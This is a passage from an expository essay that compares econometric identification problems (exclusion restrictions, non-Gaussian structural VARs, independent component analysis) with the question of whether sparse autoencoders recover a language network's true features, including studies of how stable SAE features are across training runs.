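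Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, reach a similar result without assuming a probability distribution or knowing the number of features. They assume that weights are non-negative, that each input contains at most a fixed number of features, and that any two features are nearly perpendicular. They also limit how often features occur together. If there are n features, the share of inputs with one feature that also contain any given second feature must be far below 1/√n. Any other dictionary that meets these conditions and fits the data must contain approximately the same features, or finer pieces of them.

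In an experiment with 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that recovery dropped sharply as this share approached 1/16, which is 1/√256. They had chosen the features themselves, so they could check the recovered features against the true ones.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, are more pessimistic. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions, and the second and third point in opposite directions. With weights of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the opposite features mostly cancel, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions returns the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it makes the strongest feature look weak and misses the third. No encoder could reliably do better from the activation alone, because both sets of weights produce the same activation.

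An SAE provably recovers the true features in an extreme case. The features must be independent of each other, no two may point in directions less than 90 degrees apart, and they must be so rare that when one is active, it is almost always the only one. *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (2025), an earlier version of the paper that proves this, described extreme sparsity as both necessary and sufficient for recovery. The revised theorem states only that it is sufficient.

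The table compares some of these assumptions with what researchers know about language networks. The first two measurements come from the standard SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language network.

| Assumption | What it requires for 4,096 features in 768 dimensions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reconstruction (Nelson and colleagues) | squared error close to 0 | 0.17, for activations of length 1 |
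| Nearly perpendicular active features (Nelson and colleagues) | overlap close to 0 | 0.18, compared with about 0.10 for random directions |
| Rare co-occurrence (Chen and colleagues) | far fewer than 1 in 64 inputs with one feature also contain a given other | unlikely for closely related concepts |
| No angles below 90 degrees (Cui and colleagues) | impossible, since at most 1,536 directions can satisfy it | fails for any dictionary of this size |
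| One active feature at a time (Cui and colleagues) | codes with a single non-zero weight | researchers commonly allow 32 to 150 |

The overlap figure is the sum of squared cosines between one feature and 79 others that the encoder activates on the same input, averaged over features. The theorem, however, depends on the worst sets of features, not the average. The table therefore doesn't prove that Pythia's activations lack a unique sparse dictionary, but none of these theorems guarantees that they have one.

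A standard SAE can also fail to estimate a dictionary that sparsity does identify, because its encoder computes each code in a single step. Nelson and colleagues trained a standard SAE on noiseless artificial data with 4,096 random directions, and its squared error was 0.447. They then allowed negative weights, penalised overlap and gave the encoder five steps to refine each code. This reduced the error to 0.001, and separate trainings found almost the same dictionary.

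### When the sparsest dictionary is false

Suppose a network has one feature for mammals and another for dogs. Text about a dog activates both features equally, and text about any other mammal activates only the mammal feature. If the mammal direction is (1, 0) and the dog direction is (0, 1), every dog activation is a multiple of (1, 1), and every other mammal activation is a multiple of (1, 0).

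A false dictionary could use (1, 0) for "mammal other than a dog" and the direction of (1, 1) for "dog". It reconstructs every activation exactly, using at most one feature each time. The true code for the dog activation (1, 1) has weights that sum to 2, while the false code has a single weight of about 1.41 because its column has length 1. The two dictionaries do equally well on other mammals, so the false one has the lower SAE training loss. A researcher would conclude that the network has no general feature for mammals.

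The uniqueness theorem can't single out the true dictionary here, because the true dictionary violates its conditions. The theorem requires inputs that have only the dog feature in common, but in the network any two inputs that share the dog feature also share the mammal feature. The false dictionary meets this requirement. Separate training runs could therefore produce exactly the same wrong features, just as an economist's exclusion restrictions can satisfy the rank condition and still be false.

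Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that the sparsity objective itself implies that an optimal feature never turns on only while another is active. He uses the result to explain a puzzling pattern in real SAEs. A small SAE may have one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, while a larger SAE has separate features for letters, digits and encoded text within base64. Dorrell argues that this split is not evidence that the network lacks a general base64 variable, since the method would split the hierarchy whether or not the network used it.

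A related error can make a feature look unreliable. Barez and colleagues describe an SAE feature for words that start with S, which may stay off for the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" has taken over part of its direction. The general feature is off because the method favors solutions with fewer active features, so its zero does not show that the network ignored the first letter.

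Dorrell also tested his conditions on real SAEs. The conditions held on the training dataset but increasingly failed as the test data diverged from it. This makes sense if the sparsest dictionary depends on which features occur together in the data. But the network is the same whatever texts it is given, so its own variables should not depend on the choice of texts.

### Is sparsity prior knowledge?

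Koopmans and Reiersol would have asked whether researchers assume sparsity because they know something about networks or because they want a unique answer. One good reason to think the assumption reflects knowledge of networks comes from what would happen if a network stored more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions would overlap, so each active feature would make the others harder to read.

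Suppose later layers read a feature by measuring how far the activation extends in its direction. If the feature directions are random in 768 dimensions, 39 other active features of weight 1 typically change the reading by about 0.23, so a feature of weight 1 is still easy to detect. With 400 others, the change is about 0.72, and the reading becomes unreliable. A network that stores features this way therefore needs most of them to be off at any time. Koopmans accepted knowledge of technology as a basis for restrictions, and this argument seems to qualify, provided that networks do store features this way.

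General observation also supports sparsity, since most topics are absent from most texts. A passage about enzymes, for example, rarely mentions cricket. Dorrell describes a similar intuition behind sparse dictionaries, that the world consists of parts which each contribute to only a small portion of experience.

Both arguments are reasonable, but they support only the claim that few features are active at once. SAE training goes further by selecting the dictionary that needs the least total weight, or the one that fits best with a fixed number of features. In the mammal example, the true code uses two features and the false one uses one. Both are sparse, so knowing that networks use sparse codes gives no reason to choose the false dictionary. Similarly, knowing that rain has little effect on demand isn't enough to identify the demand slope if identification requires the effect to be exactly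 zero.

Prior knowledge can also count against the theorems' assumptions. Because dogs are mammals, for example, we have reason to expect some features to occur together much more often than Chen and colleagues allow. A researcher who justifies sparsity by appealing to the structure of the world should also account for hierarchies like this one.

Researchers seem to use sparsity partly for convenience. They choose the penalty or the number of active features, as well as the width of the dictionary. Dorrell finds that as the width increases, the optimal dictionary divides the data more finely, until every direction in the data has its own feature. Each activation then needs only one feature, however the network uses that activation. A sparse fit from a very wide dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network's own variables are sparse. Like the zeros that Sims saw economists take from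 their estimates, the zeros in a fitted code result from the method, so they cannot justify it.

Nelson and colleagues go further towards choosing restrictions for the sake of identifiability. To make codes closer to unique, they add a penalty on overlap between features, which reduced the measure on Pythia from 0.18 to 0.11. They give no reason to think that the network's own features overlap so little. The penalty does not break Koopmans and Reiersol's rule as long as the goal is only a repeatable description, and Nelson and colleagues say their goal is statistical identifiability. Using the penalty to claim that the resulting features are the network's own would break the rule.

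Researchers can also make the restriction true by changing the network. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language network so that its activations become sparse combinations of an SAE's features, with little loss of performance. A more recent version also forces the feature directions to be perpendicular, which makes the codes unique. Researchers then know the codes are sparse because they trained the network to make them sparse. This is a better justification than most economists had for their exclusions, but it applies only to the altered network. The original network may have done the same tasks nearly as well with different variables.

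## Can statistical properties of the data replace outside knowledge?

Koopmans and Reiersol began their 1950 paper with a problem that an investigator can solve without any exclusion restriction, as long as the data have the right shape. Two quantities lie on a straight line, but the investigator measures both with error:

X = x + e
Y = α + βx + f

Here x is the true value of the first quantity, and e and f are normally distributed errors that average zero. The errors may be correlated with each other but are independent of x. The investigator wants to know the slope β.

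Suppose β is 2, x, e and f each have variance 2, and e and f are uncorrelated. A regression of Y on X gives a slope of 1, half the true value, because the error e adds to the variance of X but not to its covariance with Y. If x is normal, no other method can recover the slope. Two averages, two variances (4 and 10) and one covariance (4) then describe the data completely, and a slope of −1 gives the same values if x has variance 1 and the errors have variances 3 and 9 and covariance 5. Koopmans and Reiersol point out that any slope will fit if the variance of x is small enough.

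If x is not normal, the data contain more information, which statisticians summarise with cumulants. The first cumulant of a variable is its average and the second is its variance. The third is the average cubed deviation from the average, which is positive when the distribution has a long upper tail. The fourth is the average fourth power of the deviation minus three times the squared variance, and it is positive when extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. In general, the cumulants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on are the coefficients in the series

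log E[exp(itx)] = κ₁(it) + κ₂(it)²/2! + κ₃(it)³/3! + …

where E denotes an average. Jiang (2025), in *Identification and Estimation of Simultaneous Equation Models Using Higher-Order Cumulant Restrictions*, lists two properties that matter here. The cumulants of independent variables add up, and all cumulants of a normal variable beyond the second are zero. Normal errors therefore drop out of the third cumulant.

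Pairs of variables have mixed cumulants too. Let K₂₁ be the average of X's squared deviation times Y's deviation, and K₁₂ the average of X's deviation times Y's squared deviation. Then

K₂₁ = βκ₃ and K₁₂ = β²κ₃

where κ₃ is the third cumulant of x, so the slope is K₁₂/K₂₁. Suppose x equals −1 two thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time. Its average is 0, its variance is still 2, and its third cumulant is (2/3)(−1) + (1/3)(8) = 2. The data then give K₂₁ = 4 and K₁₂ = 8, and their ratio is 2, the true slope.

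The investigator can partly check the assumptions, because K₂₁ divided by the third cumulant of X must also equal 2, and so must the third cumulant of Y divided by K₁₂. But the method still assumes a linear relationship and errors that are independent of x. These are assumptions about the world, although stating them requires no knowledge of buyers or sellers.

### Independent shifts in the fruit market

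The same idea works for supply and demand. Take the market without rain, where demand is q = 10 − p + u and supply is q = 2 + p + v, and suppose that u and v are independent and that each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The market then produces only four combinations of price and quantity, all equally common:

| Demand shift u | Supply shift v | Price | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
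| 1 | −1 | 5 | 6 |
| −1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| −1 | −1 | 4 | 5 |

Price and quantity are uncorrelated but not independent, because quantity is always 6 when price is not 4. An investigator who believes the shifts are independent can therefore conclude that price and quantity are not themselves the shifts.

The rival slopes of −2 and 1/2 also give uncorrelated shifts, but they fail for the same reason. Under those slopes, the supply shift is always −1/2 when the demand shift is 2. Only the true slopes, −1 and 1, make the two shifts independent.

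Independent component analysis looks for weighted sums of the observed variables that are independent of each other. It relies on the Darmois-Skitovich theorem. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, the theorem implies that every variable that appears in both is normal. So if the true shifts u and v are not normal, two independent sums cannot share either of them, and each sum must be one of the shifts multiplied by a constant. The method still works if one shift is normal, because two sums that shared only that shift would be correlated.

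The method fails when both shifts are normally distributed. Uncorrelated sums of normal variables are also independent, so slopes of −2 and 1/2 would pass the test just as −1 and 1 would.

Even when the method succeeds, it returns the two shifts in no particular order. The investigator has to assume that demand slopes down to tell the demand shift from the supply shift.

### Shocks without exclusions

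Economists face this problem when they divide the forecast errors of a vector autoregression (VAR) among underlying shocks. *Estimation of a Structural Vector Autoregression Model Using Non-Gaussianity* (2010), by machine-learning researchers, applied the new approach but also required the variables to influence one another in a fixed order. Lanne, Meitz and Saikkonen removed that requirement in *Identification and estimation of non-Gaussian structural vector autoregressions* (2015). Their paper appeared in a journal in 2017, the same year Christian Gouriéroux, Alain Monfort and Jean-Paul Renne published a similar method.

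The forecast errors equal Bε, where ε lists the shocks. For any invertible matrix C, replacing B with BC and ε with C⁻¹ε leaves the errors unchanged, as with T for a dictionary and its codes. If the shocks must be uncorrelated, C can still rotate them. Lanne and colleagues prove that if the shocks are independent and at most one is normal, C can only reorder and rescale them. They call this result "statistical" rather than "economic" because it makes the shocks unique but does not determine what each one represents.

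The method is attractive because it lets economists test restrictions they previously had to assume. If independence has already identified the shocks, any exclusion restrictions are overidentifying, so they can be tested.

Lanne and colleagues tried this on American data from 1990 to mid-2008 (74 quarters), with four variables: output, inflation, financial conditions and the central bank's interest rate. The method produced four unlabeled shocks. Two of them raised the interest rate immediately, as a tightening of monetary policy should. One of these two also raised output, which a tightening should not do, so the economists labeled the other "monetary policy". That shock worsened financial conditions immediately. Economists commonly exclude such an immediate effect by assumption, but two tests of this exclusion gave p-values of 0.052 and 0.013, which is moderate evidence against it.

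The labelled shock may be less securely identified than this suggests. The economists assumed that each shock follows a t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution but approaches it as its degrees of freedom increase. They estimated the degrees of freedom at about 3 and 4 for two of the shocks, but at 10.5 and 14.4 for the two that raised the interest rate, with standard errors of 9.5 and 18.9. Those two shocks might therefore both be close to normal. If they were exactly normal, any rotation of the pair would fit the data equally well, so choosing between the two shocks would mean little.

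### Independence is a strong assumption

In *SVAR Identification From Higher Moments* (2022), Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Qian asked whether such methods had solved the old problem. Their main objection was that the methods assume independent shocks, which is a much stronger assumption than the uncorrelated shocks that methods based on exclusions need. Independence also rules out any link between the sizes of the shocks, and those sizes often move together. Most shocks were small during the calm decades that economists call the Great Moderation, and many were large in the Covid-19 recession.

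To represent this, they multiply every shock by a shared volatility factor:

u = τa, v = τb

Here a and b are independent and average zero, and τ is large in turbulent periods. The shifts u and v are uncorrelated, but when u is very large, τ is probably large, so v probably is too.

The worst case occurs when a and b are normal with equal variances. A plot of u against v is then a round cloud with more points far from the centre than a normal distribution would have. The cloud looks the same from every angle, so the data cannot determine the rotation, even though the method appears to apply because the data are not normal. In the fruit market, slopes of −2 and 1/2 would fit exactly as well as −1 and 1. The estimation method that Gouriéroux and his co-authors proposed would return a rotation that depends essentially on chance variation in the sample.

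Rainfall that is unrelated to the shifts would still identify demand in this market, whether or not u and v share a volatility factor.

A defender could reply that shocks are independent by definition, since economists regard them as the economy's most basic causes. Montiel Olea and colleagues accept that this is reasonable, but the method also assumes that the independent shocks are added together, which the definition does not imply. In their example, a, b and τ are independent but are multiplied together.

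Independence can at least be tested. If two shocks are independent, their squares should be uncorrelated, so Montiel Olea and colleagues measured the typical correlation between the squares of shocks estimated from quarterly US data on inflation, output and interest rates. They also ran a test of independence by Richard Davis and Serena Ng.

| Period | Typical correlation of squares | Level needed to reject at 5% | p-value in Davis and Ng's test |
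|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2019 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 0.49 |
| 1973–2019 | 0.168 | 0.120 | 0.64 |
| 1985–2019 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.92 |

Their own test rejects independence in the two shorter periods but not in the longest one, and the other test never rejects it. In one of three simulated settings, their test also wrongly rejected independence 11 per cent of the time instead of 5. The results are mixed, but they show that an economist shouldn't take independence for granted.

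### Nearly normal data

Real shocks are unlikely to be exactly normal, but Montiel Olea and colleagues think this helps little, because the shocks have to be far enough from normal for a limited sample to reveal the difference. Samples also give poor estimates of higher cumulants, since a few extreme observations dominate the estimates. This problem is called weak identification, and it also arises when rain barely affects supply.

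The American study shows how serious the problem can be. Economists measure fat tails by excess kurtosis, the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, which is zero for a normal variable. A t-distribution with 14.4 degrees of freedom has an excess kurtosis of about 0.58, but with 74 observations of a normal variable, the standard error of this measure is about 0.57. Even an economist who could observe the monetary policy shock directly would therefore have trouble telling its distribution from a normal one.

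Hoesch, Lee and Mesters (2024), in *Locally Robust Inference for Non Gaussian SVAR models*, developed confidence sets that remain valid when the shocks are close to normal. They re-examined two published studies and obtained reasonably informative sets for a model of the oil price but not for a model of labour supply and demand. How much non-normality helps can therefore depend on the market, and economists who use standard margins of error may not notice when it is nearly useless.

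The usual check for normality can also mislead, because economists generally test the forecast errors, and each forecast error is a mixture of shocks. One strongly non-normal shock can make all the forecast errors look non-normal, even if two other shocks are normal and cannot be separated from each other. Junare (2026), in *Two Gaussians, Too Many*, proposes re-estimating the VAR on many artificial samples that resemble the original. The estimates should follow a normal distribution if at most one shock is normal, but if two are, the estimates of their effects tend to form two clusters. In large samples the test can also show which shocks are affected, so an economist can keep the results for the rest. The test assumes independence, so it addresses only the objection about normality.

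### Weaker assumptions

Jiang proves that a single set of higher cumulants can be enough to identify the equations without full independence. For example, if every shock is skewed and all the mixed third cumulants of the shocks are zero, the equations are identified up to order and scale, even if the shocks are correlated. This covers some cases of the measurement problem that Koopmans and Reiersol described, where ordinary independent component analysis fails because the error e enters both equations. The measurement error has to be symmetric for this to work.

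Jiang's condition also seems to hold under a shared volatility factor. With u = τa and v = τb, the average of u²v is the product of the averages of τ³, a² and b, and the average of b is zero. The method would still need skewed shocks, so it could not work on the round cloud, which is symmetric.

*Higher-order Moment Inequality Restrictions for SVARs* (Andrade, Ferroni and Melosi, 2025) combines statistical and economic restrictions. It starts with Uhlig's sign restrictions, under which mixtures of demand and supply shocks can look like a tightening of monetary policy. It then requires the policy shock's excess kurtosis to exceed a stated minimum, without assuming that the shocks are independent. This requirement has some outside support, since many published measures of monetary policy shocks have fat tails. In American data, the sign restrictions alone showed no significant effect of policy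 on output, but adding the kurtosis requirement showed that tightening significantly reduced output.

In one of the simulations, only the policy shock had a fat-tailed distribution. This helps because a mixture of normal demand and supply shocks is also normal, so it fails the restriction. The restriction would help less if demand and supply shocks also had fat tails. If those two shocks were independent and had equal excess kurtosis, a mixture of four parts demand and one part supply would keep 89 per cent of that excess kurtosis. The restriction therefore requires specific knowledge about monetary policy shocks, much as an exclusion requires specific knowledge about buyers.

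### What if the relations are not linear?

All these methods assume that the observed variables are weighted sums of the shocks. *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World* (Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2024) shows that without this assumption, independence and non-normality identify almost nothing, because nearly any function of the data could be one of the shocks.

A slight departure from linearity can make independent component analysis misidentify the shocks. Suppose that u and v are independent and normal with equal variance, so that price and quantity are also independent. If the statistician records a slightly curved function of the price, such as its logarithm over a narrow range, the recorded price is no longer normal but is still independent of quantity. Independent component analysis will then identify quantity as one shock and price as the other, and attribute all the variation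 in quantity to a single shock, when demand and supply each explain half. No test can detect the mistake, because the recorded data satisfy every assumption of the method. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller give another example of this mistake, in which both true shocks are non-normal.

By contrast, if economists observe a shock directly, linear methods still estimate a weighted average of its effects, even when the relations are nonlinear. The same holds for a good proxy, provided that it and the shock rise together on average. The historical work of measuring shocks therefore gives economists some protection against nonlinearity that the statistical methods lack.

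*A fully nonlinear structural vector autoregressive model identified via independent innovation analysis* (Virolainen, 2026) presents a method that allows curved relations. The method uses an observed variable that changes the distributions of the shocks, and assumes that those distributions have a particular form. The shocks must be independent of each other given that variable, so they may all become larger at the same time if the variable accounts for the increase. Under these assumptions, the method recovers the shocks up to order and sign, and the economist then labels them by their estimated effects.

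Virolainen applies this to oil prices and American industrial production, using an index of economic uncertainty as the observed variable. The index does not appear in the equations for oil prices and production, so in the model it can affect them only through the shocks. A reader could dispute this exclusion restriction by arguing that uncertainty makes firms cut production directly.

### What this suggests about sparse features

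None of these economists discusses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so any lesson for SAEs is an inference. The most direct lesson is that researchers in both fields obtain uniqueness through assumptions about the distribution of the latent variables. Economists assume independence and non-normality, and SAE researchers assume sparsity.

Near-normality is probably a smaller problem for SAEs. A feature with weight 1 on one input in a hundred and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95, compared with 0.58 for the monetary policy shock. Researchers can also collect millions of activations instead of 74 quarters of data. The problem could return if some of a network's variables are active on most inputs and have roughly normal weights. The shape of the data could not separate two such variables, and an SAE might divide them arbitrarily. Checking that the activations as a whole are non-normal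 would not reveal this, for the reason Junare gives about forecast errors.

A common intensity factor could also cause trouble. If some passages produced stronger activations than others, so that all the weights in a code rose and fall together, the weights would not be independent, and a method that relied on independence would no longer be justified. Sparsity is less vulnerable, because multiplying a code by a constant does not change which weights are zero. But if a passage's activations are three times as strong, the same proportional error adds nine times as much squared error, so training would favour dictionaries that suit the strongest passages.

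A factor that changes how many features are active could do more damage. Suppose half the passages are simple and half are complicated, and each feature is active on 0.1 per cent of the simple ones and 1 per cent of the complicated ones, with no other relationship between features. Each feature is then active on 0.55 per cent of all passages, but on 0.92 per cent of the passages where another given feature is active. Two features would therefore occur together about 1.7 times as often as if they were independent, and some theorems about sparse dictionaries require such overlaps to be rare.

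The equation h = Dz is also an identifying assumption, because it holds only if features combine additively. If a network combines some of its variables in a slightly nonlinear way, an SAE might still find a unique dictionary that fits well but contains the wrong directions. The economic examples show that this can happen with independent components, but whether it happens with sparse codes is an open question.

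In both fields, naming a shock or feature is a separate step from identifying it, but economists start with more information. Lanne and colleagues had four shocks to choose from and firm expectations about how tighter policy affects interest rates and output. A researcher with thousands of features usually has no such expectations to check a name against, so the name could be wrong even if the feature is unique.

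## What do repeated trainings of sparse autoencoders show?

Researchers can test whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds the same features every time by training it twice on the same activations, changing only the random initial weights, and comparing the two dictionaries of learned features. The comparison bears on three claims that are easy to confuse: that a single dictionary performs best on the training task, that training finds it, and that it contains the network's own variables.

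If a single dictionary were best and training always found it, any two runs would learn the same features, though perhaps in a different order. When two runs disagree, at least one of those assumptions must be false, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Several dictionaries might do equally well, or training might miss the single best one because it gets stuck at a local optimum, a dictionary that no small change can improve.

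Disagreement between runs is weaker evidence about the network's own variables. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) made artificial activations from 80 known features and trained SAEs with room for 160. The true features and their best matches in an SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so each SAE had found nearly all of them. But the average between matched features of two SAEs was 0.77. With so much spare room, an SAE can hold several rough copies of one true feature, and the copies vary between runs.

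Agreement between training runs is also weak evidence that the learned features are the network's own variables. Principal component analysis finds the same components on every run, whether or not the network uses them, and repeated trainings could all produce the false dictionary for dogs and other mammals.

Repeated training can therefore test statistical identifiability but not structural identifiability. In their paper on identifiable SAEs, Nelson and colleagues concede that structural identifiability is "impossible to evaluate" without access to the true concepts. They treat agreement between runs as a prerequisite for structural identifiability, since two different accounts of one mechanism can't both be correct.

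Their earlier paper on representation learning achieved structural identifiability by adding assumptions about how the data was generated. In one application, Nelson and colleagues separated biological differences between cells from differences between laboratory batches in microscope images. Laboratories can record which batch an image came from, so part of the result can be checked, but nobody has comparable records for the variables of a language network.

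### How often features reappear

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two top-k SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximise the average similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their features. A pair with about 131,000 features, trained on the larger network Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent.

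A cosine threshold of 0.7 is fairly generous, because it allows two directions to be up to about 46 degrees apart. But most features were either clearly similar to their partners or clearly different from them, so a slightly different threshold would probably not change the results much.

Paulo and Belrose also trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. About 35 per cent of the features in any one of the nine SAEs appeared in none of the others. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

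Some of the features that did not reappear were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its partner in the other SAE responded to short strings of characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A researcher with only one of these SAEs would have had no reason to doubt the country-name feature.

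Song and colleagues were more optimistic. They trained top-k SAEs with 16,384 features on another layer of Pythia-160M and reached an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features. This is an average similarity, whereas the 42 per cent is a share of features, so the two are not comparable. They had also chosen the training settings that made three runs agree most. Between two of their SAEs, 83 per cent of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58.

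In the largest experiment, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. But 52 per cent of the features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, while 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

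The features that don't reappear tend to matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable features from the codes, and sets of unstable features four times as large because unstable features are rarely active. Removing the stable features did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation and word fragments. Common features also agree more closely across trainings than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the average cosine between matched features rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. Low overall agreement can therefore hide good agreement about the features that contribute most to reconstruction and prediction.

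Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Stability therefore depends on something the network learned, not only on the texts or the design of the SAE. This makes stability better evidence of learning than a high-scoring description, but a stable feature could still be a mixture of the variables the network learned.

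### Why the runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between runs to training, because the SAE's loss has many local optima. Gerasimov and colleagues think much of it comes from ambiguity in the dictionary. Suppose a network has many features whose directions lie in one plane. A few directions are enough to reproduce every point in that plane, and many different sets of directions would work about equally well. Two runs could then learn the same plane but describe it with different features.

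To see whether this could cause instability, they created 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of them in a shared plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The data determine the plane but not the directions within it, much as the data in Koopmans's example determined the ratio of two income effects but neither effect by itself.

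The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. The directions that best summarised the unstable features of one run also summarised those of other runs well. But the unstable features took up 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 per cent for stable ones. A subspace that large constrains the features much less than a plane would. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all instability arises this way.

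As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, so stopping training too early does not fully explain the instability. Local optima could still be responsible, since more training does not free an SAE that is stuck in one.

Researchers may not need many runs to find the unstable features. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes six statistics computable from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, a predictor based on these statistics scores the stable one higher about 87 per cent of the time. A predictor based only on how often a feature is active does so 61 per cent of the time.

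### Making the runs agree

Song and colleagues argue that repeated trainings of a top-k SAE should in principle agree, because training pushes the SAE towards the conditions of a uniqueness theorem: exact sparsity, accurate reconstruction and a dictionary that gives each activation only one sparse code. In their test on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time, the average cosine similarity with the true features was 0.97 for a top-k SAE and 0.63 for a standard one.

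The theorem offers little support for larger SAEs. It guarantees uniqueness from a particular collection of codes, which has 940,800 members in this small example. Song and colleagues trained on only 50,000 activations, so their SAE did better than the theorem guarantees. For 4,096 features with 40 active, the collection would contain more than 10¹⁹⁴ codes.

Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally well while using different features. Agreement about the dictionary is therefore not enough to interpret the features, because researchers name features after the inputs that activate them.

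On artificial data, their three changes to the standard SAE (negative weights, an overlap penalty and a five-step encoder) had made both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly repeatable. The table shows the effect of adding the changes one at a time on Pythia-160M, where each code had 40 active features. The last column is calculated from the overlap they report.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Average cosine between matched features | Active features that two runs share |
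|---|---|---|---|
| Standard top-k | 0.166 | 0.813 | about 23 of 40 |
| Negative weights allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | about 31 of 40 |
| Overlap penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | about 28 of 40 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | about 22 of 40 |

Allowing negative weights gave the largest improvement. The version with all three changes had the lowest reconstruction error, but its runs agreed with each other slightly less than the standard SAE's runs did. On a vision network, the overlap penalty did make the codes more stable, but the five-step encoder again made them less stable.

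Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, because training fails to find the best dictionary. That may be right, but their results fit another explanation equally well. Pythia's activations might have no unique sparse dictionary, in which case even perfect training could produce different dictionaries. The artificial data did have a definite answer, because they had built it from a sparse dictionary.

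### Changing the size of the dictionary and the data

Two runs that differ only in their random start rely on the same assumptions, so they can produce the same errors. A more demanding test changes something that should make no difference if the assumptions are true. Economists did this when they tested overidentifying restrictions by comparing the demand slope estimated from rainfall with the slope estimated from wages.

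Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) devised tests of this kind for SAEs in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each of a network's activations is a sum of a few "atomic" features with non-negative weights, and that the directions of those features are far enough apart for each activation to have only one such description. If the inputs cover enough combinations of features, the atomic dictionary is unique in the strong sense that any smaller dictionary describing every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

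An SAE usually has too few features to represent every atom, but Peng and colleagues prove that, with a suitable sparsity level, it should still recover the most common ones. A small dictionary could save space by replacing "French" and "legal" with one feature for French legal texts, but it would then describe French poetry and English contracts poorly. As the dictionary grows, it should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

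They tested this on two networks that turn texts into vectors, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature SAE for the Gemini network, 73 per cent of the directions had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. The figure for the Llama network was 69 per cent. Few directions should have such matches if an SAE's features are mainly a product of its size.

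They also trained SAEs on different collections of text to test whether the features belong to the network rather than to one collection. Between 26 and 59 per cent of SAE directions matched across collections, compared with a median of 1 per cent and a maximum of 15 per cent for principal components. Principal component analysis clearly fails this test, although it would pass one that only repeated the training on the same text.

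These results count against the view that SAE features are arbitrary. They are less decisive about the atomic theory, which predicts that "many" features will persist but can't predict how many because it contains an unknown constant. That makes it hard to count 40 per cent persistence as a failure if 70 per cent counts as a success. Features could also persist because different collections of text have similar topics and phrasing. In the fruit market, rain and wages gave the same wrong demand slope when both exclusions were false in matching ways, and two SAEs could produce the same wrong feature for a similar reason.

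Peng and colleagues also predicted that a large enough SAE would recover both a general feature and the specific ones beneath it. Testing this could have refuted the idea that larger dictionaries only divide features more finely. They measured how well the best single feature detected each category in labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. On average, detection at every level was best in SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 features.

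In some cases, a general feature got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. The feature for texts beginning with "a" did this, as the theory predicted. But Peng and colleagues had allowed more active features in the larger SAEs. When they allowed the smaller SAEs just as many, the temporary loss disappeared, which suggests that it was caused by too strict a limit on active features rather than by the size of the dictionary.

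Even if the theory is true, it does not determine the direction of a nested feature. Suppose the mammal direction is (1, 0), the dog direction is (0, 1), and a text about a dog has weights 3 and 2, which gives the activation (3, 2). A dictionary with (1, 0) for mammals and (−1, 1) for dogs gives the same activation with weights 5 and 2. Each feature is active on the same texts in both dictionaries, but deleting the dog feature leaves (3, 0) with the first dictionary and (5, 0) with the second.

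### When the sparsity level is wrong

Many researchers treat the number of active features as a choice between simpler codes, which use fewer features, and better reconstruction, which needs more. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether this choice also changes which features the autoencoder learns.

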